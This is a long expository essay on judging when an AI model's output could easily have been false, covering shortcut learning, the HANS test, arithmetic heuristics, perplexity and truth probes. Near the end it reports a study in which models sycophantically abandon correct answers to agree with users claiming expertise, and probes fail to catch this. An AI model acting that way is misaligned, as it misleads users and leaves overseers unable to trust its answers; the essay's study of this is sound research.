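The formula contains only p and q, so any classifier with 99% accuracy has a stability of 0.144 at this limit, whether its errors are scattered at random or all concern SARS patients. The measure adds nothing to the accuracy figure, because the worst possible change picks out the model's mistakes, whatever they are. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) makes the general point that any statistical finding breaks down if we allow arbitrary shifts.

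The measure is more informative when some errors are more serious than others. Namkoong and colleagues simulated a queue in which the cost of a delay rose with its length. A neural network trained to schedule the jobs had an average cost of 1,869, slightly better than the 1,904 of a simple rule based on each job's waiting cost and how fast it could be served. But when they set the limit at about twice the network's average cost, the simple rule had the higher stability, 0.236 against 0.225. The rule also held up better when they simulated changes such as a sudden rise in the number of jobs.

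For labels that are only right or wrong, the remedy is to restrict which changes count. The evaluator names some features of the cases and lets only their frequencies change. Among cases with the same named features, everything stays as it was. Suppose that two detectors are each wrong about 1% of patients, that 1% of patients have SARS, and that only this share can change:

| | Detector with concentrated errors | Detector with even errors |
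|---|---|---|
| Error rate for SARS patients | 90% | 1% |
| Error rate for everyone else | about 0.1% | 1% |
| Stability if anything can change | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Stability if only the share of SARS patients can change | 0.169 | Infinite |

The detector with concentrated errors reaches the 10% limit when SARS patients make up about 11% of the total. The other detector never reaches it, because it does equally well with and without SARS patients.

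Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend a similar restriction in *The s-value* (2021), where they describe the unrestricted measure as potentially very conservative. Namkoong and colleagues applied their restriction to models that predict whether people on low incomes have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. Two models they had trained on survey data from 2015 were almost equally accurate on other people from that year, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. To compare the stability of such models, the researchers let only ten of the 396 variables change, including education, employment and enrollment in Medicaid, the public insurance program.

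This method works only if the evaluator chooses the right features to vary. Someone who lets age and sex vary but doesn't think of SARS may conclude that both detectors are stable. The method also can't cover anything missing from the original data. If nobody in the data had SARS, the divergence to any setting with SARS patients is infinite, so the calculation excludes all such settings.

The size of a change also doesn't show how easily it could happen. A rise in SARS from 1% to 11% of patients has the same divergence in a city with regular outbreaks as in one that has never had any. An evaluator can use stability to identify which changes to worry about, but still needs to find out how likely those changes are where people will use the model.

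### Williamson's objection

In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson (2009) holds that safety is "modal, not probabilistic, in structure", so it depends on what is true in the close possibilities, however probable each of them is. He therefore rejects treating "could easily have happened" as a matter of frequency, as we have done so far.

An event that could easily happen is usually also likely to happen. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of an unreliable old car, which could easily break down and is quite likely to. A lottery is an exception. With a million tickets, the belief that a particular ticket will lose has a one-in-a-million chance of being false, which is below any threshold we would use for a detector. Pritchard nevertheless counts the belief as unsafe, because that ticket could easily have won. That would explain why people hesitate to say that the ticket holder knows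 they have lost before hearing the result.

Williamson is also concerned with how small risks add up. Suppose a doctor has 100 "Covid" results, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. If she can accept any result with a risk of error below 5%, she can accept each of them. But the chance that all 100 are true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she can't accept that all 100 patients have Covid, even though this follows from beliefs she may hold. Williamson wants to keep the principle that people can extend their knowledge by competent deduction. His account keeps it because if each diagnosis is true in every close case, all of them are true together in every close case. The account also implies that people sometimes know things that are objectively improbable, which he accepts for extreme cases.

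Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think this is a serious drawback. They imagine many people who each drop a marble and believe that it will land on the floor. Quantum mechanics gives each marble a tiny chance of passing through the floor, so with enough people, at least one marble very likely will. It seems natural that anything very likely could easily happen, so in some close possibility one of the marbles goes through the floor, which makes its owner's belief unsafe. But everyone is in the same position, so it would be arbitrary to say that only some of them know where their marble will land. If none of them knows, then whether I know where my marble will land depends on how many other people are dropping marbles, which is absurd.

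They see three ways to keep both safety and ordinary knowledge. We could allow a few errors among the close possibilities, judge closeness separately for each person or belief, or deny that very likely events could easily happen. The last option preserves Williamson's principle about deduction, but it breaks the link between safety and danger that made safety attractive. In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, Williamson notes that some of the central issues arise for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge.

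Allowing a few errors is close to the definition with a threshold, and Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio list problems with that definition. Under it, a doctor might know that a patient has Covid, and know that if he does she should isolate him, without knowing that she should isolate him, because the small risks of error in the two beliefs add up. The definition also counts some lucky beliefs as safe. In their example, someone strikes a dry match and expects it to light. The friction fails to light it, but a rare burst of radiation does. Her belief is true in nearly all the close possibilities, yet she seems to have been right by luck.

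A defender of the threshold can accept that the ticket holder knows the ticket will lose. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio have some sympathy for this view, because it is very hard to explain why we can't know this when much of what we do claim to know carries similar risks. Zhao and Baumann (2020), in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*, argue that current versions of safety can't explain both why we know things by induction and why we don't know that a ticket will lose. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues, against Pritchard, that closeness has no advantage over the strength of probabilistic evidence.

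Vandenburgh explains the lottery differently. Before the draw, nothing in the ticket holder's evidence is causally connected to the winning number, so a cutoff cannot rule out the possibility of winning, however improbable it is. A newspaper that reports the winning number is connected to it, so its readers can know who won even if a misprint is as likely as a winning ticket. A working detector is more like the newspaper than the ticket. But his cutoff applies to each error separately, so it also lets small risks accumulate. For example, 50 people say they will come to a party, and each has a 10% chance of staying away. If 10% counts as negligible, the belief that all of them will come can be causally safe, even though it has only about a 0.5% chance of being true.

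Williamson may be right about knowledge, but his definition is of little use to someone who has to test a detector. Hospital A had one SARS patient among 1,000 people. A test can measure how often the hospital sees SARS, but it can't settle whether that patient is a close possibility for the person now in the waiting room. Even when single outputs pass the threshold, that doesn't justify conclusions that combine many of them. To be 95% sure that all 100 diagnoses are correct, the doctor would need each one to be false no more than about 0.05% of the time.

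### Who decides where the setting ends

The false share depends on where we draw the setting's boundaries. Suppose a hospital is like hospital A for eleven months of the year and like hospital B during a one-month SARS outbreak. Over the whole year, 8.8% of its "Covid" results are false. That figure is far too high for the eleven ordinary months and far too low for the month of the outbreak.

Vandenburgh prefers local frequencies, which a person would find by sampling from their own environment. He admits this is open to dispute, citing experiments in which many people said the driver among the fake barns does know. What counts as local is also open to choice. He discusses a clock that an enemy leaves alone 1% of the time, when it really is 8:22, and sets to 8:22 at all other times. Someone looks at the clock while it is left alone and reads the correct time. Vandenburgh thinks they can know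 the time, because tampering is rare among the clocks nearby. But a person who relied on this clock every day would care about its own record, and it is almost always wrong.

The clock example suggests that the boundaries of the nearby cases should depend on the decision being made. A doctor interpreting one result needs the error rate for this hospital, this month and patients like this one, as far as anyone can measure it. A health authority that wants to buy the detector for every hospital needs the error rate at each hospital, not an average. Both should set the boundaries before they see the errors.

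The mathematics doesn't fix the threshold either. Vandenburgh leaves open whether his cutoff is the same everywhere or varies with the context. In a hospital it should vary, because a false "Covid" result that keeps someone at home for a few days is less serious than one that puts a SARS patient on a ward full of people with Covid. The people harmed by these errors are mostly patients, so there is a case against letting the developer choose the threshold alone.

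### When people change the setting

Unlike SARS patients, who don't try to look like Covid patients, attackers deliberately make their inputs look like whatever the model will accept. Vandenburgh treats attacks as another change in the setting. Where they are common, even a correct output from a genuine input is unsafe, because a manipulated input could easily have produced the same output. He suggests that text and image generators could cause a similar change for human readers. If enough of the stories and photographs on social media were fake, readers would need further evidence to know that any of them was genuine.

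Past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks. In the hospital example, the number of SARS patients rose, but the detector's error rate for them stayed at 90%. Attackers look for inputs that work and reuse them, so the number of attacks and their success rate can both rise as soon as one attacker finds a weakness. A hospital can reduce this risk without changing the model by controlling who can add images to its records. Vandenburgh notes that this isn't possible for inputs such as social media posts, where the model itself may have to withstand attacks.

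People can also change the setting without meaning to deceive anyone. Vandenburgh cites computer science research on performative prediction, which deals with people who change their behavior because of what they know about a model. Suppose hospital A starts giving a bed at once to everyone with a "Covid" result. Doctors nearby notice and begin sending it all their patients with serious chest infections, including those with SARS. The false share of 1.9% that the hospital measured described the patients who came before the new policy. The hospital has to measure again once the doctors have adjusted, and perhaps again if its response to the new figure changes whom they send.

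## Finding the heuristic and building cases that break it

The hospital in our example could count its false "Covid" results because somebody already knew that the detector confuses SARS with Covid. Usually nobody knows in advance which cases a model will get wrong. To find out, an evaluator can:

1. guess which feature the model relies on;
2. build cases in which that feature and the correct answer come apart;
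3. measure how often the model is wrong about them;
4. find out whether such cases occur where people will use the model.

Researchers often stop after measuring the errors. They then know that the model's rule fails in some cases, but not whether an output could easily have been false in ordinary use.

### Guessing the feature

In 2020, several groups published networks that seemed to detect Covid accurately in chest x-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what they relied on. The 408 x-rays of Covid patients came from a public collection assembled from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 x-rays without Covid came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore tell the two groups of patients apart by any consistent difference between the sources, such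 as the cropping. The networks did well on new x-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on x-rays from Valencia, Spain.

To find the features responsible, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Their method starts from a comparison image x′, here an x-ray without Covid, and gradually blends it into the patient's x-ray x. The importance of pixel i is

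average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the network's output and ∂f/∂xᵢ is how strongly it responds to that pixel at a random point in the blend. The average covers many such points and many comparison images.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for Covid.

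DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to alter x-rays of patients without Covid to look like x-rays of patients with it, and vice versa. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of Covid, but they also added and removed letters and changed the brightness at the borders. This method can reveal features nobody had suspected, although a person still has to interpret the changes.

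McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied programs that decide whether one sentence implies another. Before testing any model, they suspected that such programs answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. That rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but it also gives yes, wrongly, if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

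MNLI, a standard training collection with 392,702 sentence pairs, contains 2,158 pairs that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by learning a separate rule about negation while keeping the one about shared words.

### Testing the guess

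DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between the x-rays of a patient with Covid and a patient without it. They measured the change in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's predicted probability of Covid. The swap lowered the log-odds by 5.63 for the patient with Covid and raised them by 13.85 for the patient without it. An increase of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn odds of one in a million into roughly even odds.

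As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. No patch lowered the Covid patient's odds as much as the letters did, and only four raised the other patient's odds by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image multiplied the odds by about 700. The figures for the letters come from one pair of images, so they show how much the letters can matter but not how often the letters would change a diagnosis.

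McCoy and colleagues built a much larger test, HANS. It covers the rule about shared words and two narrower versions, which apply when the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, or a complete phrase or clause within it. For each rule, they wrote five sentence patterns where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each pattern. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, and verbs that appeared often enough in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so strange sentences or unfamiliar verbs can't explain a failure.

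They tested four models trained on MNLI. The ranges cover the three rules:

| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | HANS pairs the rule gets right | HANS pairs the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA, which ignores word order | 72% | 97–100% | 1–3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1–2% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2–11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 4–16% |

Guessing would score 50% in either HANS column. People recruited online scored 76% on HANS overall and did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes or no. The pairs are harder than those in MNLI, but people's mistakes don't follow the rule.

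McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs with the same patterns to the training data. BERT got essentially every HANS pair right, and its accuracy on MNLI didn't fall. But when they left passive sentences for which the answer is yes out of the new pairs, BERT got all sentences of that kind wrong, although it had got them right before the extra training. It had probably learned that a passive first sentence means no. An evaluator therefore has to look for new heuristics after removing an old one.

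### Finding rules inside the network

For arithmetic, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for rules in the networks' internal calculations. They studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer at once, without writing out any working. The researchers' method was roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on "226 − 68 =" and on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =".
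2. Run it on the first problem again, but give one component the value it had in the second.
3. Measure how far this moves the model from the first answer toward the second, and repeat for the other components.
4. For the components that matter most, find out which problems activate them and which answers they favor.

The smallest components Nikankin and colleagues examined were neurons, single numbers in the calculation that change with the input. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for nearly normal performance. Many followed simple patterns. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others responded to the last digit, to a particular remainder after division or to two identical numbers. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of certain answers, and together they gave 158 the highest score. The researchers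 call this a "bag of heuristics".

They checked the explanation by switching off all the neurons that followed one pattern. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because neurons that followed other patterns still contributed to the right answer.

A bag of simple rules could in principle be as accurate as a proper algorithm, though Nikankin and colleagues contrast the two. For example, if the result is between 150 and 180 and ends in 8, it must be 158, 168 or 178. If it also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, it must be 158. Each of these clues is a genuine reason for the answer, unlike the letters on an x-ray.

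In practice, the neurons don't always respond when they should, or don't favor the right answer strongly enough. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered problems had more matching neurons on average, and the neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly weaker on those problems. Even this detailed explanation is therefore a poor guide to which problems the model will get wrong, and testing the model on the problems directly would be more useful.

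### Testing without guessing a feature

An evaluator who knows the true rules of a subject can look for errors without first guessing a heuristic. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with the street map of Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on directions between the start and end points of taxi trips. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" and "east". Nearly every move the models suggested was legal, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

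Vafa and colleagues then compared different routes to the same intersection. If two drivers are at the same corner and going to the same place, the same moves should be open to both. The model trained on shortest paths allowed both drivers the same moves in only 10% of cases, and a model trained on random walks through the streets did so in 50%. The map the researchers drew from the random-walk model's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over each other. Adding errors at the same rate to correct routes gave a much more accurate map, so occasional mistakes don't explain the impossible streets.

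To see whether this mattered in practice, they introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with a randomly chosen legal one. These are the shares of routes that were still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each step | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

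The shortest-path training routes averaged about 40 moves, so a 1% chance of a detour at each move means a detour on roughly one trip in three. The failure rate rose by nearly as much, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route fail.

Checking one move at a time can easily miss such problems. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 disks high. Players may drop a disk into any column that isn't full, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, although it keeps no record of the board.

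Their own measures depend on a threshold for how probable a move must be to count as one the model would accept. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends this work with adversarial sequences and avoids such thresholds.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a way to test whether a model trained on planetary orbits has learned Newtonian mechanics. Correct predictions of a planet's position wouldn't settle the question, since Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a law of force. The test is to fit the model repeatedly to small artificial datasets that are consistent with Newton's laws, and examine how it extends them to new cases. Many functions can fit a few examples, so the ones the model tends to produce show its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of patterns it learns most readily.

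This test is about what a model can learn next. A model that failed it would have a rule that doesn't hold for some new physics problem, but its predictions for ordinary planets could still be reliable.

### Explanations that mislead

Vafa and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple program that tries to read a fact off a network's internal numbers, to find the driver's current intersection. It was right more than 90% of the time for all three trained models, including those whose routes failed after detours. Someone who relied on the probe might have concluded that these models had a good map of Manhattan, but a network can contain information without using it correctly.

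McCoy and colleagues cite research in which BERT did well on grammar tasks that require telling subjects from objects. But it misclassified every HANS pair in which the subject and object had swapped places.

Saliency maps can be misleading because they show where an important feature is but not what it is. A highlighted lung could mean the network responds to signs of infection, or to the image's contrast there. The choice of comparison images can also change the map, though DeGrave and colleagues found similar results with comparison images from a different source. Vandenburgh adds that users may have trouble judging whether the highlighted features are the right ones.

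An explanation can also cause unnecessary alarm. Vandenburgh's model that calculates z = x + 0.3xy is never wrong, but a saliency map for the input x = 1, y = 1 could reasonably highlight the irrelevant feature y as well as x.

Suppose instead that the model calculates

z = x + cy

and answers "x = 1" when z is above 0.5. If c is 0.3, y can move z but can never push it over the threshold alone, so every answer is correct. If c is 0.6, the model is wrong whenever x is 0 and y is 1. An explanation would mention y in both versions, and the way to tell them apart is to test x = 0 with y = 1. Even with c = 0.6, the answer "x = 1" could easily be false only if that combination could easily occur where people use the model.

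### Do these cases occur in ordinary use?

| Model | Cases that break it | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Covid x-ray networks | X-rays that other hospitals made differently | Easily false at a new hospital |
| Sentence models | The same words with a different meaning | False somewhere; how easily depends on the texts |
| Llama3-8B on arithmetic | Problems for which the clues don't add up to the right answer | Easily false for multiplication, less so for addition |
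| Shortest-path taxi model | Missed turns and closed streets | Easily false for a driver who has to change route |

Nobody swaps letters between patients' x-rays in practice, so that experiment alone doesn't show that a diagnosis could easily have been wrong. The networks' much worse performance on ordinary x-rays from Valencia is better evidence. Hospitals mark their images and position their patients differently, and a new hospital's practices may bias many patients' results in the same direction. Each hospital still has to measure its own share of false "Covid" results.

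*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that a review a year into the Covid pandemic found a lack of clinically viable x-ray models, and it gives shortcut learning as one major reason. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a similar problem in models for detecting a collapsed lung, which did worse when the test left out images with chest drains. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so a model can use the tube as a sign of it. But patients who still need a diagnosis usually have no drain yet, so the model is weakest on the patients for whom doctors most need it.

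The word rule is right for 2,158 of the 2,419 MNLI pairs it applies to, or 89%. Its 11% error rate is above the 5% threshold we used for the detector. BERT may do better because it can treat negation separately. The rule applies to fewer than 1% of MNLI pairs, so it has little effect on overall accuracy there. The rule would matter more to a company that used BERT to compare contracts, where confusing "the tenant pays the landlord" with "the landlord pays the tenant" could be expensive.

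Some ordinary arithmetic problems break the model. Nikankin and colleagues tested numbers from 0 to 300 with results small enough for the model to write as a single token. Llama3-8B got about 3% of additions and 16% of multiplications wrong. By the same 5% threshold, its products could easily have been false, but not its sums.

Drivers often miss turns and find streets closed, so the taxi model's failures would matter on the road. But if the app requested a completely new route after each detour, with the driver's position as the new origin, the request would be an ordinary one again and the model would probably do well. The software around a model can therefore affect how easily its output could be false.

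BERT and Llama3-8B are old models, so their failures are evidence of what training can produce, not of how often current models fail. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so they can work through a subtraction digit by digit. We can't tell from Nikankin and colleagues' results whether such a model still uses a bag of heuristics for the whole problem or only for single steps. The researchers also note that models that split numbers into single digits might behave differently. An evaluator can test a current model by running HANS-style pairs or a range of arithmetic problems with the reasoning switched on. The written steps are an explanation that also needs testing, for example by changing one step and checking whether the answer changes.

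### Do right answers need right reasons?

Testing a detector at a second hospital won't expose a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognize a patient's sex from an x-ray, at new hospitals as well as the original one. If more men than women have Covid at both hospitals, a detector can become more accurate by recognizing men. The researchers conclude that even the performance that remained in Valencia may partly have come from shortcuts.

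A reliabilist can reply that there is no flaw to expose. Vandenburgh cites the view that a worrying explanation matters only if it leads to errors in practice. If sex helps to predict Covid at every hospital that uses the detector, using a patient's sex makes the results more accurate.

But a doctor already knows the patient's sex. Suppose the odds of infection are twice as high for men as for women, and both the doctor and the detector allow for this. If she treats the detector's result as independent evidence from the lungs and combines it with her own estimate, she will count the patient's sex twice and treat men's odds as four times as high. To avoid this, she needs to know what the detector's answer is based on, even if the detector is accurate.

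Vandenburgh also thinks that people can reasonably object when an algorithm makes decisions about them based on the wrong features. A man might object to a Covid diagnosis based mainly on his sex, even if it was correct. This objection is ethical and would remain even if all the detector's results were safe.

It seems reasonable to believe a model's output, even if it was produced for the wrong reasons, when such outputs are rarely false in that setting, as on the coast where every bird is a gull. The right reasons matter more in a new hospital, where a genuine sign of illness is more likely to stay reliable than a style of lettering.

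### What the search can miss

An evaluator may change each suspicious feature in turn, find no errors and still miss a weakness. Suppose that a model calculates

z = x + 0.3y + 0.3w

and again answers "x = 1" when z is above 0.5. If x is 0, adding only y or only w raises z to 0.3, and the answer stays correct. If both are present, z is 0.6 and the answer is wrong. With 20 such features there are 190 pairs to test, and more than a million combinations in total.

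The evaluator also has to come up with the features. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people can recognize, and they name this as a limitation. About 9% of the most important neurons fit none of the types and may follow rules that nobody has thought of yet.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* automates part of the search with programs that each look for one kind of shortcut. If such a program can distinguish the Covid x-rays in a collection from the other x-rays, the collection contains that shortcut. The programs found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

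One of those three was BIMCV, from the same project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues with their Covid x-rays from Valencia. DeGrave and colleagues had expected fewer shortcuts in the Valencia data because all the images came from one region. But when they trained networks on these x-rays and x-rays without Covid from another Valencia collection, the networks again did well on new images from the same sources and badly on images from elsewhere. Both findings can be true because a collection without differences in sharpness and contrast can still contain other shortcuts, and combining it with a second collection can introduce new ones.

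## Judging how unfamiliar the case is to the model

A search for shortcuts can miss some, so an evaluator may also want a warning that doesn't depend on knowing which shortcut a model uses. Models tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data, and an evaluator can estimate that difference in several ways. A high estimate is a reason for caution, but no estimate can show whether the output is true or false.

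### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), based on the text so far. If a text resembles the training data, its tokens should get fairly high probabilities. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

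Perplexity is a rough guide to what was in a model's training data, and evaluators can calculate it without access to those data, which most developers don't publish. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* using OLMo, a family of models with public training data. Sets of statements whose word sequences appeared more often in the data tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

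Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and a false statement can be very predictable. Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a model may well have seen that claim often.

### Confidence and disagreement

A classifier's own confidence is the cheapest signal. The network calculates a score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

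Accepting a label only when its probability is above a threshold can let through errors on unfamiliar inputs, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the labels' scores. Suppose a network has two labels, "gull" and "warbler", and the score for "gull" is 3 points higher. The network's confidence in "gull" is then 95%. If a strange photograph contains twice as much of whatever raised the score, and the difference doubles to 6, confidence rises to 99.8%. An input can therefore get a higher confidence because it is further from anything in the training data.

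Disagreement among models is harder to obtain. The evaluator trains several networks on the same data from different random starting values, gives them all the new input and calculates how much their probabilities vary:

disagreement = (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²

where p_m is the probability that network m gives to "gull", p̄ is the average of these and M is the number of networks. If one of two networks gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is 50% and the disagreement is about 0.2. If both give 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero. The second photograph may just be blurred, while the first is probably of a kind that the training data left open.

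Networks that learned the same shortcut will give the same wrong answer. If every training photograph of a gull had water behind it, ten networks might all label the warbler "gull". In a real example of shared errors, the strange poses that Alcorn and colleagues designed to fool one network also fooled others.

### Support from nearby training examples

Virani and colleagues' rule, described earlier, allows a classifier to output "I know" only if the training examples near the new input all have the label it has just returned. They base the rule on the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Since nobody can check whether a label is true while using the classifier, they settle for justified belief. They argue that high average accuracy can't justify an individual label. Nearby training examples can justify it because they are evidence about the part of the data where the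 input falls.

How to choose the neighbors matters. A classifier that always looks at the ten nearest examples will find ten even if the new input is nothing like any of them. If it looks only within a fixed distance ε, it may find none and return "I don't know". (Unlike a certified radius, this distance is measured to the training examples.)

Virani and colleagues recommend looking for neighbors in at least two layers of the network, one near the input and one near the output. An attack that changes the predicted label can move the input close to examples of the wrong label in the last layer, so that many neighbors there would support the wrong prediction. In the first layers, though, distance often has little to do with what a picture shows.

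They compared these rules with a confidence threshold on handwritten digits, using a network that was right about 96% of the test digits. They also altered the digits to fool it:

| Rule for accepting a label | Ordinary digits accepted | Accuracy on those | Altered digits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above a threshold | 62% | 99.8% | 85% |
| A fixed number of neighbors agree | 67% | 99.9% | 22% |
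| All neighbors within ε agree | 59% | 99.7% | 0% |

All three work well on ordinary digits. Under attack, the confidence threshold accepted more digits than before, and only 2.6% of the labels it accepted were right.

The fixed-distance rule did worse on traffic signs, where it accepted 14% of the altered pictures, nearly all of them with wrong labels. Searching for neighbors is also slow in large networks. The neighbors may also share the feature the shortcut relies on instead of the relevant one, as in the network that represents only backgrounds.

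### True and false statements in unusual wording

Haller and colleagues wanted to know whether unfamiliar wording affects only a language model's answers or also its internal representation of what is true. They studied ten open models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1 and 70 billion adjustable numbers each. Their method was as follows:

1. Take statements, or questions with proposed answers, that are known to be true or false.
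2. Alter them with typos, stray punctuation, translation into French or Spanish, or the word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*. These changes keep the meaning. A further change, negation, reverses the truth value.
3. For each altered version of the collection, measure how well a probe can separate the true statements from the false ones.
4. Plot this separation against the version's average perplexity and fit a line. A steep downward slope means that the separation gets worse quickly as the wording becomes less familiar.

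Two of the three probes are small classifiers, one linear and one non-linear, that take the model's internal numbers at the end of the statement as input. The third, P(True), prompts the model with the question of whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. AUC, the measure of separation, is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

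For Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, a collection of simple facts about things like cities and animals, all three probes started at 0.96 or higher. The slopes were negative on all four collections:

| | True-False | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (questions needing some reasoning) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
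| P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |

The paper is inconsistent about the first column. One sentence gives −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.43 for the linear one, but the full results and a later comparison of the collections both give −0.43 for the non-linear probe. The difference doesn't matter, given standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08. Haller and colleagues also call the slopes standardized, although a fully standardized slope with a single predictor can't be below −1. The slopes are safer to use for comparison than to read as amounts of lost AUC.

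The slopes varied widely between models. On True-False, the non-linear probe's slope was −1.53 for the largest Llama and only −0.07 for the smaller Gemma. Several other Gemma slopes were close to zero or even positive, so the claim that separation declines in every model seems too strong. But a flat slope is a good sign only if the probe performed well to begin with. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes because its probe started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. The effect of size also depended on the probe. The largest Llama's slope was steeper than the 8B model's for the non-linear probe but shallower for P(True), which is closer to what a user sees.

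Haller and colleagues repeated the experiment on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in the usual test. The probes separated true from false better on these questions, but as the wording became less familiar, the separation declined at least as fast as it had on the full set. The non-linear probe's slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for the full set, and P(True)'s was −0.67, compared with −0.59. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model's representation of the truth would survive a change of wording.

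This matters for safety because users could easily have worded most questions differently. If a model would have given a false answer to another natural wording, its correct answer depended partly on the user's choice of words. As with a photograph whose label changes, this could count against the correct answer on Williamson's version of safety but not on Sosa's.

But the experiment doesn't show that the answers would have been false. A probe's AUC can fall while the model still answers correctly, and AUC is an average over many statements, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular answer was unsafe. Some of the alterations, such as adding a comma after every fifth character, are also unrealistic. Haller and colleagues accept this limitation and would have preferred natural rewordings, but these are hard to generate automatically.

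They retrained the two internal probes on each altered version, so the decline isn't just due to old probes failing on new wording. But they chose each model's best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, which could explain part of the decline. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that how well probes separate true from false depends heavily on the layer, and that the separation emerges in later layers for reasoning tasks than for factual ones. Unusual wording might also move the information to another layer.

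Two of the alterations show how perplexity can fail as a warning. Translation hardly changed perplexity but reduced the non-linear probe's AUC more than the perplexity would suggest. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the internal probes' AUC, but it made P(True) worse. After negation, the information was still inside the model, but the model used it less well when prompted.

Familiar topics weren't always more robust either. Questions on American history had a low average perplexity of 6.3 and a steep slope of −1.80, while those on electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of −0.20. The history questions were much longer, and the engineering probe started at only 0.64, which may partly explain the difference.

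### Truth probes on new kinds of falsehood

If probes can separate true statements from false ones, a user might run one on each answer instead of judging how familiar the case is to the model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a probe can be trusted outside the material it was trained on. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and used five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and judgments about right and wrong.

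Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but they barely beat chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic answers, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements counted as lies. In that test, the truth and the user's expectations are exact opposites, so a probe that tracked either one would have scored close to 0 or 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that these probes tracked neither.

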